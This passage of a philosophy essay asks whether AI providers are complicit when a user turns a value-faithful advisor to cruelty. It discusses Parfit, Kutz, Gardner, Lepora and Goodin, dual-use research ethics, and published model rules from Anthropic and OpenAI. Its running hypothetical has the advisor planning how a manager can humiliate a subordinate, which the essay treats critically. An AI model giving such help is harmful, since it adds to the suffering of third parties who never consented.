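That helps the provider less than it seems to, because Parfit treated blame as a separate question. He said that blame attaches only to individuals. He contrasted a "Causal View", on which blame depends partly on how much harm someone caused, with a "Kantian View", on which it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do. He preferred the Kantian View, although he doubted that anybody deserves anything. On the Kantian View, two gunmen who each mean to kill, and don't know about each other, are both as guilty as a successful murderer.

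Parfit found it harder to judge gunmen who each know that the other will fire. If they agreed on it beforehand, each was wrong to agree, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. If they did not, their motives matter. He added that a person who cares about consequences should hold back if there is even the slightest chance that enough others will too, and if holding back can't make things worse. He allowed that this can change if the person who holds back would suffer a pointless loss. A provider that refuses may lose customers, so it could claim this exception, but only if it had good reason to think that its refusal would achieve nothing.

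The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original appeal to what the group does. It suggests that in these cases whether an act is wrong depends on the intentions of the person acting. That test condemns the gunmen more clearly than the provider, whose fault is more likely to be indifference than intent to harm.

A consequentialist could also blame both providers simply because blame might make them behave better. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Williams was answering, treated blame in roughly this way. Williams objected that blame used this way works only if people don't realise why they are being blamed. Someone who is blamed asks whether the blame is fair, and will resent it if they learn that the critic considered only whether it would be effective.

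### What to do and whom to blame

Critics of the replaceability defence can reply that replaceability bears on what someone should do, but that blame for doing it is a separate question. Glover drew a similar distinction between choosing an action and judging a person. He used it to criticise the policy of refusing to take part in wrongdoing whatever the consequences, as the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had urged people to refuse to take part in lies. Glover thought we could admire people who refuse and still think that refusing was sometimes the wrong decision. By the same reasoning, we can think badly of someone even if their decision did no harm.

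The reply is convincing when the rival's situation changes without the provider knowing. Suppose the rival went bankrupt the night before the manager asked for advice. In the invented example without newcomers, the provider's added harm would rise from 1,000 acts to 5,000, but what people at the provider knew, chose and cared about would be the same. If blameworthiness depends on those things, the provider would not be five times as blameworthy.

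A defender can repair the view by counting the harm the provider had reason to expect it would add. The bankruptcy would then make no difference. The expected amount does seem relevant, since someone who knowingly adds 5,000 cruel acts shows more disregard for the victims than someone who reasonably expects to add 1,000. But the repair does not solve the collective problem, because each provider could predict the other perfectly and still expect to add almost nothing.

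It also matters whether replaceability was the provider's reason for acting. If the provider would have offered the advisor even without a rival, the rival's existence did not influence its decision and shows nothing good about its motives. This is probably true of the first company to enter a market, and of many that follow because they expect to make money. George is different, because he would take the job only if somebody worse was going to do it. If he took it to slow the research down, and succeeded, it would be harsh to blame him much for the weapons.

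So the reply defeats the claim that replaceability removes blame, but replaceability may still reduce it. A provider may deserve little blame if it stays in the market to keep cruel users away from something worse and does reduce the harm. That does not excuse it for telling the manager how to humiliate his subordinate, since it could have stayed in the market and refused him.

Added harm is useful for estimating how much suffering a provider could have prevented, but it fails as a limit on blame because it would excuse both gunmen. Sartorio, in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that people can be morally responsible even for things they did not cause. Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law who has written about complicity, holds that a person can share the blame for what others do without making a difference.

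## The view that the provider is an accomplice

A getaway driver takes no money from the till, but most people would blame him for the robbery and not only for his driving. Philosophers call blameworthy involvement in someone else's wrong complicity. If the provider is complicit in what the manager does, it shares blame for the humiliation itself, not just for the extra suffering that the advice caused. The subordinate could then complain that the company helped the manager humiliate her, even if he would have found another way to do it.

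The getaway driver in a robbery is an easy case. In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) adds a harder one, a dealer who sold the robbers their shotgun and failed to check the buyer's police record, and asks whether the dealer is among the people who committed the robbery. A provider that serves anyone looks more like the dealer than the driver, and philosophers disagree about what would make someone like the dealer an accomplice.

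### Joining in and making a difference

Kutz's account centers on participation. Under his "Complicity Principle", quoted in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* (Collins and de Haan, 2021), people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. Taking part means doing one's share of something one thinks of as a joint project. The participants' ideas of the project must overlap enough for each to say truthfully "we did it".

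The firebombing of Dresden shows why Kutz sets aside the difference each person makes. Hundreds of planes took part and about 35,000 people died, so the outcome probably would have been the same if one pilot had been ill that day. The essay *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* points out that the airmen still had a moral connection to the firestorm that somebody at home in Iowa lacked. There would be something wrong with an airman who thought that he need not care about the firestorm because he had not affected the number of deaths.

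Parfit's two gunmen are also to blame under Kutz's principle, provided they planned the shooting together. The principle is harder to apply to two rival AI companies, which share no project with each other and perhaps none with the manager.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner argued that nobody can be an accomplice without making a difference. He thought that wrongdoers and their accomplices both change the world, but that accomplices do it by affecting what the wrongdoer does. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death through him, but only the hitman is the killer. Gardner borrowed the word "nonproxyable" for acts like killing and torturing, which one person cannot perform through another. Humiliating someone seems to be another such act. The manager humiliates his subordinate, and the company commits a different wrong by contributing to the humiliation.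 This also answers the worry that blaming the company would treat the manager as a mere link in a chain, because the company can be an accomplice only if he is a responsible agent.

Gardner thought that help can make someone complicit even when the wrongdoer didn't need it. Suppose somebody lends tools to a burglar who could have got in without them. She has contributed to the burglary that took place. She has also prevented the one that would have taken place without her help, but Gardner thought she can't use this to offset her contribution unless preventing that other burglary was her reason for lending the tools. He gave the same answer to the arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. But he insisted that the help must actually assist the wrongdoer, so a failed attempt to help may be wrong but isn't complicity.

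Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that a helper can be complicit in a wrong without having made a difference to it. He was thinking of the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending the legality of abusive interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. Kutz thought the lawyers shared in the wrong even though many of the abuses would probably have happened if they had refused, and some may have happened before they wrote anything. He also described a helper who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first breaks. The burglar may never need the spare tools, but Kutz thought it was enough for complicity that they might have made a difference.

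A change to the manager's case separates the two views. On Monday the advisor gives him a plan for humiliating his subordinate at Thursday's meeting, but on Tuesday he loses his temper and does it his own way, without using the plan. For Gardner, the provider is not an accomplice to what happened on Tuesday, because its advice had no effect. For Kutz, the lack of effect would not clear a provider that had joined in. Kutz seems right about the burglar's friend, but that may be because we imagine the friend hoping the burglary succeeds when he hands over the spare tools. Without that hope, an unused bag of tools would be a rather weak reason to blame him for the burglary, and an unused plan would be an even weaker reason to blame a company that had never heard of the victim.

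### Helping without joining

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set a lower threshold than Kutz. Their book draws on emergency medical work in war zones, where an aid organisation may find that it is feeding or treating people who commit atrocities. On their account, an accomplice has to meet three conditions:

- The accomplice contributes voluntarily to what someone else does.
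- The accomplice knows about the contribution, or is at fault for not knowing.
- The accomplice knows that the other person's act is wrong, or is at fault for not knowing.

They criticise Kutz for treating contributing and participating as the same thing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining it.

In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a woman wants to drug her husband so that he sleeps while she sees her lover. A doctor who knows the plan prescribes the drugs for a huge fee. He doesn't care whether the affair goes well, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another. The doctor and the woman have no common purpose, but he is plainly complicit in what she does to her husband. A company that sold the manager advice after learning what he wanted it for would be in much the same position.

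Lepora and Goodin stand between Gardner and Kutz on whether complicity requires a causal effect. In the précis of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort". They call a back-up assassin's shot "potentially essential" even when the first assassin's shot is fatal, because hers would have mattered if the first gun had jammed. They judge a contribution by what the helper could reasonably expect at the time, not by how things turned out. Monday's unused plan therefore counts, since the manager might well have followed it.

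Each of the two rival providers also makes a potentially essential contribution, because its advice would have made the difference if the other had refused the manager or gone out of business. Parfit needed a principle about groups to blame both. Lepora and Goodin can blame each one separately, though perhaps not very much if the other was almost certain to step in.

Catholic moral theologians had long divided helpers in a similar way. A formal cooperator shares the wrongdoer's aim, and such help is always wrong. A material cooperator helps without sharing that aim, and such help may be justified. The eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori permitted material cooperation if the helper's own act was not evil in itself, the helper had a good intention, and the reason for helping was strong enough given how serious the wrong was and how closely the help was connected with it.

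Someone who joins in a wrong, in Kutz's sense, is close to a formal cooperator. The doctor is a material cooperator, and Liguori would hardly have accepted his fee as a good enough reason to cooperate. A provider that cooperates only materially with the manager would still need a good enough reason, and might point to the advisor's benefits for everyone else.

### A formula for the helper's blame

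How much blame does an accomplice deserve? Lepora and Goodin make it depend on four factors, which *Digital complicity* (2018), an essay that applies their framework to technology companies, sets out as an equation:

**blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

- **RF is the responsibility factor.** It depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew that the act would contribute, and knew that the other person's conduct was wrong. If any of these is missing and the helper was not at fault for the ignorance, RF is zero, and so is the blame.
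- **BF is the badness of the principal wrong.** This means the badness of the humiliation, not how bad a person the manager is or how much blame he deserves.
- **CF is the extent of the contribution.**
- **SP is the extent to which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.** Someone can share part of a purpose, or hold it as one motive among several.

Deliberate ignorance doesn't excuse a helper. Lepora and Goodin take into account what the helper "could and should have known". On their account, a helper should have known something if they could have discovered it and it was worth the time and effort to discover. By that standard, anyone planning to offer the public an advisor that serves any values should have spent an afternoon considering what it would do for cruel users.

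*Digital complicity* applies the same standard to Facebook's part in spreading political misinformation. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former vice-president of the company, said in 2017 that "we kind of knew something bad could happen", although he and his colleagues had not imagined the harm that followed. The essay concludes that Facebook was complicit, since nobody forced it to act and its ignorance may have been negligent. This seems a fair judgement about responsibility, but a vague sense that something bad could happen is weaker evidence than a warning about a particular harm, and would support a lower RF than full knowledge would.

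Centrality, one of several components of the contribution factor, is roughly the probability that the wrong will happen in a way that needs the help. Suppose the manager will humiliate his subordinate in exactly one of three ways: an outburst in the corridor (probability 0.5), weeks of silence (0.2), or a carefully timed appraisal (0.3). If he needs the advisor only for the appraisal, the centrality of its help is 0.3.

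Lepora and Goodin also consider how many chances and choices lie between the help and the wrong, and whether anyone can reverse the effects of the help. They distinguish people who make a plan from people who follow one, and consider whether helpers adjust what they do as the plan unfolds. These distinctions count against an AI advisor more than against a hammer, because the advisor's output may be the manager's plan, and he can tell it how she reacted and ask for a revised version.

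The four providers below all contribute to the same humiliation. The values are invented, with BF set at 10 and CF at 0.3 throughout.

| Provider | RF | SP | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that some users are cruel | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6 × 10 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0) | 1.8 |
| Has flagged this manager as cruel and still serves him | 1 | 0 | (1 × 10 × 0.3) + (1 × 0) | 3 |
| Markets the advisor to cruel people | 1 | 4 | (1 × 10 × 0.3) + (1 × 4) | 7 |
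| Could not have foreseen the misuse | 0 | 0 | (0 × 10 × 0.3) + (0 × 0) | 0 |

These numbers illustrate the formula's structure and are not measurements. Nobody can observe that a humiliation has a badness of 10, and the table gives no reason to think that the provider with a score of 7 deserves exactly seven-thirds as much blame as the one with a score of 3.

The structure does matter. Flagging the manager raises the result from 1.8 to 3, although he does the same thing and his subordinate suffers just as much. If a provider answered only for the harm it adds, the flag would make no difference. A low contribution also reduces blame much more for some providers than for others. If CF fell from 0.3 to 0.01 because the manager could easily get help elsewhere, the provider that had flagged him would drop from 3 to 0.1, while the one that marketed to cruel people would drop only from 7 to 4.1.

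A marketing company that sells subscriptions to bullies shares some of the manager's purpose, even if it only wants his money. It needs its customers to be pleased with the results, so it has a reason to want the humiliations to succeed. A friend who also hated his victim would share more of his purpose. The doctor wanted only money too, and Lepora and Goodin deny that he shared the woman's purpose at all. But unlike the company, he would have been happy for her plan to go wrong, as long as she paid him again.

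The equation has at least two weaknesses. First, shared purpose adds the same amount however bad the wrong is. If the manager planned only a petty unkindness with a BF of 1, the wrong would be one-tenth as bad, but the marketing company's result would be 4.3, more than half of its original 7. Giving SP a lower value when the shared purpose is less serious could fix this. Second, the equation gives the marketing company a result of 4 even if it contributes nothing. Lepora and Goodin say that acts which could never have any causal effect on a wrong are not complicit in it, however blameworthy they may be in themselves. So the equation applies only to helpers who contribute something, or might have.

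### The unfiltered advisor

Most providers would not market to bullies, and many would say they had never heard of this manager. It is harder to judge a provider that sets no moral filter, knows in general that some users will be cruel, and helps this manager as it helps everyone else. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this provider bears some blame, as the 1.8 in the table illustrates, but on Kutz's account it may bear none.

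The argument against calling the provider an accomplice is that it has no joint project with the manager. He wants his subordinate to suffer, while the people who built the advisor want a successful product and perhaps want its users to live by their own values. They would presumably be appalled if someone told them that "we" had humiliated her.

But the provider did offer to help every user pursue his values, whatever they were, and the manager took up the offer. If we describe the project as helping this man get what he values, both were engaged in it. Collins and de Haan object that Kutz requires people's attitudes only to be "sufficiently" similar, which they think weakens the connection between what someone wills and what we blame them for. The objection has some force here, because whether the provider joined in depends on how broadly we describe what the two parties were doing. The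 broad description seems to count too many people as participants, since by the same reasoning a translator who promised to translate anything would be a participant in every letter he translated.

Even if the provider is not a participant on Kutz's account, it may still be to blame on other grounds. A separate chapter of *Complicity* covers facilitation, in which one person aids another's wrong without intentionally promoting it. On Gardner's account, if the advice made a difference to what the manager did, the provider contributed to his wrong and has something to justify. Gardner acknowledges further questions about what an accomplice must know or intend, but does not try to settle them.

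The doctor's case is a good reason to prefer Lepora and Goodin's threshold to Kutz's. The doctor shares nothing with the woman except a transaction, yet few people would say that he has no part in what happens to her husband. But because he knows exactly what she intends, his case supports blaming a provider that has flagged the manager much more clearly than one that knows only that cruel users exist. The second provider's blame depends on what it should have found out, and reasonable people could put its RF well below 0.6.

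### If every helper is an accomplice

A power company also knows that some of its customers are cruel, and the manager needs electricity to use the advisor. His landlord and broadband supplier are in a similar position. If knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, all of them seem to be accomplices, and so is almost everyone who sells anything to the public. Under that standard, the accusation is too broad to be worth much.

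Lepora and Goodin reply that someone who meets their minimum conditions has only "a case to answer", and may have a perfectly adequate answer. Their book opens with a doctor's account of a soldier in a war-torn country who asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She had no doubt that he should not rape anyone, but she said yes, reasoning that a victim would be better off without an infection or an unwanted pregnancy as well. Although she was advising him on how to commit a terrible wrong, most people would want to hear her reasons before blaming her. The provider also has a case to answer, but it can't give the doctor's answer, because its advice makes the subordinate's suffering worse.

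Defenders of this view can add that complicity comes in degrees. The manager could humiliate his subordinate during a power cut, and many choices lie between generating electricity and timing a cruel remark, so the power company's contribution might be 0.001 where the advisor's is 0.3. If the power company's other values were the same as the general-knowledge provider's, its result would be 0.006, which is small enough to ignore.

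That reply works for a single customer. But if the company supplies 5,000 cruel managers, the results add up to 30, ten times the result for the provider that flagged one manager and kept serving him. That can't be right. Lepora and Goodin's formula assesses one act of complicity at a time, and they could say that the company made one decision to supply the public, not 5,000 decisions to help bullies. But an AI company could say the same about offering an advisor to everyone. We would then have to judge that decision as a whole, and a formula for single acts gives little guidance on how to do that.

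Gardner offers a better way to separate the advisor from the power company. He doubts that people should care less about others' wrongs than about their own, but he thinks that each of us is usually better placed to prevent our own. If we tried to police everyone else, we would waste a lot of effort and probably do it badly. Refusing to help with a wrong is usually easier than stepping in to stop one. A power company would have to investigate its customers' private lives to find the cruel ones, and could punish them only by cutting off their electricity. The manager tells the advisor what he wants and why, so the provider could refuse that request without investigating him further or depriving him of anything else.

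*Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema, 2016) further distinguishes between enabling, facilitating and condoning harm. It also separates accomplices who are morally responsible for the outcome from those who are only tainted by the wrongdoing. We might say that a power company is at most tainted by its cruel customers. But Mellema also holds that the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy, so clearing the company completely would require denying that supplying electricity is such an action.

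Kutz can avoid most of the objection by requiring participation, since the power company plainly doesn't participate. But that requirement also excludes the doctor. An account that starts with a broad definition of complicity and then distinguishes degrees of blame seems better than one that excludes him at the start, provided that nobody takes "complicit" to settle how much blame someone deserves.

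### Why sharing blame does not divide it

Blaming the provider more doesn't mean blaming the manager less. If we learn that the provider flagged him and went on helping, that counts against the provider, but it doesn't make his cruelty more excusable, because he knew what he was doing and wanted to do it. People who defend either of them may speak as if there were a fixed amount of blame to divide, as there is with damages. If a court awarded the subordinate £30,000 and made the provider pay £10,000, the manager would have £10,000 less to pay.

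In Lepora and Goodin's formula, the provider's blame depends on how bad the humiliation is, not on how much blame the manager deserves. They deny that a wrongdoer's blame and an accomplice's blame are directly related. In one of their cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more blame because Jim acts under duress. Jim is less to blame because he was threatened, not because someone else is also to blame. If Sam had merely encouraged him, Jim would have no such excuse, and the manager has none either.

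Some philosophers doubt that one person can be to blame for another's conduct. *Epistemic Complicity* (Boult 2024) quotes H. D. Lewis, who was especially certain that nobody can be responsible, "in the properly ethical sense", for what someone else does. On Lewis's view, the provider can be to blame only for giving the advice. Accepting this would weaken the accomplice view less than it may seem, because what the advice was for is part of what makes giving it bad. Gardner can agree that the provider answers for its own act, since he thinks an accomplice's own act is to contribute to someone else's wrong.

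Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of people's blame, meaning what they are to blame for, from its degree, meaning how much they are to blame for it. They consider three principles for harm that several people do:

- Each person is to blame for a separate portion.
- The portions overlap.
- Each person is to blame for everything, as Kutz holds.

They object that Kutz's principle gives two looters' blame the same scope, even if one quietly follows others into shops they have broken into while the other runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. They would widen the scope of each person's blame the more the participants share intentions, influence each other and know what the others are doing.

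By that test, the provider and the manager overlap only a little. They don't share an intention to hurt her, and the provider may not know that he exists, but its advice influences what he does. If the provider flags him and keeps advising him, it knows more, and the overlap grows. The provider is then partly to blame for the humiliation, though the manager remains fully to blame for it.

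## The view that the provider answers for the risk it creates

Months before the manager signed up, people at the provider decided that the advisor would take every user's values as its standard. They never decided to help him humiliate his subordinate. We could therefore judge the provider for its policy rather than for what one user did with it. The provider would then be to blame if the policy imposed an unreasonable risk on third parties like the subordinate, who may suffer from advice they never asked for. Otherwise it would not be to blame, even when a particular user did something terrible with the advisor's help.

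The power company is less to blame on this view than under a formula for single acts of complicity, because supplying the public does far more good than harm and no cheap precaution would improve that balance. It is much less clear that the same is true of providing an advisor that serves any values whatever.

### Recklessness and negligence

A driver is reckless if he overtakes on a blind bend without good reason, knowing that something may be coming. A driver who never thinks about the danger is negligent if a reasonably careful person would have thought about it. Recklessness is usually worse, because the reckless driver knew of the danger and went ahead. But some people fail to notice dangers because they care so little about others, and their negligence may be nearly as bad.

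A provider would be reckless if its staff had discussed cruel users, expected them to do serious harm, and released the advisor without precautions because adding them would have delayed the launch. It would be negligent if the subject had never come up. Neither fault requires anyone to want the subordinate humiliated. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about research that others could misuse. It calls for attention to how institutions organise and reward the work, as well as to what researchers intend. It also warns that hinting at recklessness tends to silence researchers when they ought to be discussing the danger.

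A reckless driver is at fault even if the road turns out to be empty, but an accomplice needs a wrong to be an accomplice to. If two companies release identical advisors with identical precautions, and by luck only one attracts a manager who uses it to humiliate someone, only that company can be complicit in the humiliation, though both are equally reckless. Complicity can also occur without recklessness. A company might take every sensible precaution before releasing its advisor, and then one of its employees might read the manager's messages and decide to help him anyway.

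### Research that others could misuse

Biologists have worried about decisions of this kind for much longer. A study of how a virus spreads might help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, call this the dual-use dilemma. In a passage quoted in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, they describe it as a dilemma for the researcher "because of the potential actions of others". They conclude in their 2008 book, which has the same title as the 2007 work, that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harmful misuse is great. A terrorist who used the research would be fully to blame for the attack, but the scientist might still have been wrong to do the work.

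People can misuse almost anything, so a definition of dual use that counted every possible misuse would cover most of science. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, proposes looking at whether people are actually able and willing to use something for bad ends. A provider that advises a large public would find it hard to deny that some of its users are able and willing to misuse the advice. If 0.5% of people are cruel, as in the invented example, a random group of 1,000 users has more than a 99% chance of including at least one cruel person.

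Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, adds that a real problem arises only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether one may go ahead. He examines a common response, scientific isolationism, which holds that scientists may make their decisions without morally appraising how the knowledge is likely to be used. A provider that calls its advisor a neutral tool takes much the same position. A physicist could defend this position by saying that nobody can foresee where basic research will lead, but that defence is much weaker for a product that starts by asking users what they value.

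A biologist can think about how others might misuse her results, keep dangerous samples locked up and report anything suspicious, though she can't be expected to stop terrorism. In *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues (2011) argue that researchers and policy-makers share a responsibility to seek out and provide information about possible sources of harm. They want precaution to be a flexible moral principle that depends on context and leads to practical routines. For an AI company, one such routine would be to invent cruel users before release, give the advisor their values and read what it recommends.

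The provider's position is easier than the biologist's in two ways. A company that runs the advisor on its own computers can change it overnight, whereas the biologist can't take back a published paper. The advisor also writes a separate answer for each user, while every reader of the paper gets the same text. The advisor as a whole has good and bad uses, like the virus study, but a plan for humiliating one particular woman at Thursday's meeting has hardly any good use.

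### Who can get hold of the software

In *When AI Moves Downstream*, the computer scientists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf consider how responsible programmers are when other people use their software in new projects. They think it depends on the software's features. In their view, the developer of a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, has little responsibility for what others write with it. The developer of DNA-matching software has more, because the data are sensitive and the software has one special purpose. They also consider how close the software is to the hardware, how risky it is, and how much its developers know about its future users or can control who uses it.

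They find that most of these features count towards holding AI developers responsible for later uses, but that a general purpose counts against it. A value-faithful advisor looks general, since it will help with anything. But it differs from a compiler, which translates whatever the programmer writes without knowing the user's purpose. If the advisor's provider compared the two, the comparison would fail for the same reason as the one with a navigation app.

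Grodzinsky and colleagues also hold that developers are more responsible when they have less control over who uses their software. We usually excuse people for what they can't control, so this makes more sense as a judgment about the decision to release the software. Someone who gives the public something powerful, knowing that anybody may pick it up, takes a bigger risk than someone who can choose the users. Developers who restrict harmful uses, for example with enforceable contracts, should be less responsible for what happens later. Those who could try to limit the harm and don't are guilty of an ethical failure.

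For a commercial provider, the most important of these points is control. Developers of open-source software lose control of it when they publish it, because anyone may copy and alter it. A company whose users log in to its own servers keeps a good deal of control, so it can't claim that misuse was beyond its control.

### A test for the release

To decide whether releasing the advisor would be reasonable, a provider could work through four steps:

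1. Estimate the added harm against the baseline.
2. Estimate the added benefit in the same way.
3. Find out who would suffer the harm and who would get the benefit.
4. For each available precaution, compare the harm it would prevent with the benefit it would cost.

The fourth step follows the advice in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* that scientists consider whether another approach could bring similar benefits with less risk. A release passes the test if the benefits outweigh the harm and the provider has taken every worthwhile precaution.

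In the invented example with a million users and no rival, the 5,000 cruel users committed 5,000 extra acts a year because of the advisor. Suppose each of the 995,000 decent users gets a benefit worth 1 unit a year. This ignores any harmless help the cruel users get and any pleasure they take in cruelty. The one available precaution would prevent 3,000 of the extra acts (60%) but would also turn away 1% of the decent users, or 9,950 people. Nobody knows how many units of harm a humiliation does to its victim, so the table uses three values.

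| Invented policy | Added acts | Decent users served | Balance if an act costs 100 units | Balance at 300 | Balance at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the precaution | 5,000 | 995,000 | +495,000 | −505,000 | −2,005,000 |
| Release with the precaution | 2,000 | 985,050 | +785,050 | +385,050 | −214,950 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each act of cruelty does 100 units of harm, the advisor does more good than harm even without the precaution. Skipping the precaution would still be unreasonable, because the provider would be choosing to allow 3,000 extra acts of cruelty a year, which do 300,000 units of harm to their victims, to save decent users from losing 9,950. At 300 units an act, the release does more good than harm only if the provider takes the precaution, and at 600 the provider shouldn't release the advisor at all.

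For every humiliation the precaution prevents, about 3.3 decent users lose a year's benefit from the advisor. So the provider could reasonably skip the precaution only if a humiliation were less than about 3.3 times as bad as a year's use of the advisor is good. Few people who have been humiliated at work would rate the harm that low.

A provider can also pass the test when it refuses a precaution. If the same reduction in harm meant turning away 40% of decent users, they would lose 398,000 units. At 100 units per act, the precaution would prevent only 300,000 units of harm, so skipping it would improve the balance.

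A company can't subtract the harm its rival would have done and still take credit for all the benefits. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a study of people who worked on open-source software for deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or videos of real people. The developers thought their own part insignificant because other projects could have replaced it. But a rival that would have helped the cruel users nearly as much would presumably have helped the decent ones nearly as much too. If a rival would have supplied 80% of the help, the provider's added harm falls to 1,000 acts and its added benefit to 199,000 units. The precaution then prevents 600 acts and reduces the benefit by 1,990 units, still about 3.3 units for each act prevented.

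### What two companies ask of their models

Some AI companies already publish rules for their models that weigh harm in roughly this way. The rules also mean that these models are not purely value-faithful advisors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, introduced in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. The company writes that "direct harms are generally considered worse than facilitated harms", where facilitated harms are those that happen through someone else's free action. Its example is that a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, even if both behaved wrongly.

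Anthropic says the weight Claude should give to a possible harm depends on factors including how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect, and the "counterfactual impact" of helping, which is lower when the information is freely available. But Anthropic would still have Claude hesitate over step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere. It also doesn't treat refusing as automatically safe, since refusing has downsides too, as it would for the 9,950 people in the invented example.

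The closest match to the risk view is an exercise in which Claude imagines 1,000 different people sending the same message. Anthropic says that because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. It may help with other tasks even if most of the people asking intend harm, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to everyone else is large.

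The result of the exercise depends on what the manager types. If 1,000 managers ask how to deliver a harsh appraisal, most of them probably have a poor performer and feel bad about it. If they ask how to make it hurt as much as possible because they enjoy that, it's hard to think of many decent reasons for the question. Anthropic has a similar pair of examples, in which Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who wants the knife to kill his sister. Humiliation is a less clear case than murder. It is closer to the document's category of help with acts that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society", where Anthropic asks Claude to take care and use its judgement.

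OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's post on the February 2025 edition, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, said that no idea was inherently off limits "so long as the model isn't causing significant harm to the user or others". The company reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation and that minimising harm is another of the five. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness does not mean literal obedience, and that users direct the model only within limits set by OpenAI and by the developers who build on it.

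In the manager's case, being faithful to his intent conflicts with minimising harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the spec's five values often conflict, so the spec has to be about trade-offs. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model learn what to do in difficult cases. Lawful cruelty to one colleague may well be a difficult case, since it is bad enough to worry about but far too minor to fall under a rule about weapons.

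Under the test, published rules count as a precaution only to the extent that they prevent harm in practice. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. A company that wrote excellent rules but never checked whether its models followed them would have done little to protect the subordinate.

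### Victims who get none of the benefit

The table adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them. But the subordinate loses 100 units, while the gains go to strangers who had help choosing a restaurant. Telling her there were nearly a million of them doesn't seem to answer her complaint. Roads are easier to defend, because most pedestrians who risk being run over also rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances.

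A defender can reply that before the release nobody knew who the victims would be, and that almost everyone was much more likely to gain from the advisor than to suffer because of it. This is a fair answer to someone with an ordinary chance of becoming a victim. But people who work for a cruel man or live with one run most of the risk and often can't easily leave, so it is a poor answer to them.

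The defender also replies that we can't forbid every risk to people who get nothing in return, because that would ban kitchen knives, telephones, and possibly psychology textbooks. This seems right, but it shows only that some such risks are acceptable, not that we should decide which ones by adding up small benefits until they outweigh a large harm.

One alternative is to compare people's complaints one at a time. The subordinate would lose 100 units without the precaution, and a decent user whom the provider turned away would lose 1. By this standard, the provider should take the precaution even if it turned away 40% of decent users, because none of them would lose nearly as much as she would. But the same comparison seems to prohibit releasing the advisor at all, since some victims would remain and each would lose more than any user gained, and it would prohibit kitchen knives for the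 same reason.

A defender could compromise by using the totals to decide whether to release the advisor and giving individual complaints extra weight when choosing precautions. The provider would then have to accept some precautions that lowered the overall balance, though not every possible one. It isn't clear where to stop, and reasonable people could disagree about the 40%. They would have much less to disagree about at 1%, where the totals and the individual complaints both favour the precaution.

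### What a justified release leaves to answer for

Suppose the provider passes the test because it takes the precaution and the benefits outweigh the harms, but cruel users still commit 2,000 extra acts a year. Lepora and Goodin think someone can be right to contribute to a lesser evil and still have something to answer for. On their view, an aid worker who feeds a militia because the refugees would otherwise starve still has to answer for feeding it.

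In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver must still answer to the parents, because he caused the death and had a duty to guard against deaths of that kind. The driver should acknowledge his part, explain what happened and show that he took care. It would be callous to call it bad luck and drive off. Kiener draws here on Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who can't take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

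The provider also had a duty to guard against harm, and its advice contributed to some. One could object to the comparison because the manager freely chose to humiliate the subordinate, whereas no one else's choice came between the lorry and the child. But the driver could explain himself more easily than the provider could. He can say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. The provider would have to tell the subordinate that it had expected about 2,000 such acts and had decided that the advisor was worth it.

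Defenders can reply that a provider may have to answer for harm without being to blame for it. Kiener makes this distinction, and allows that someone who shows due care can escape blame. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss a related idea from the philosopher Goetze, that developers may feel ashamed of harm done with their software, and accountable for it, without being directly to blame, as parents may feel about what their children do. They accept this for some cases, but think developers who fail to reduce the risks beforehand are more directly accountable.

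The defenders seem right about a provider that passes the test. It would be harsh to blame the provider for a release that was better than every alternative, though it still owes victims an honest explanation and owes future victims a better precaution if one is found. If it ignored the subordinate's complaint, it would be to blame for that.

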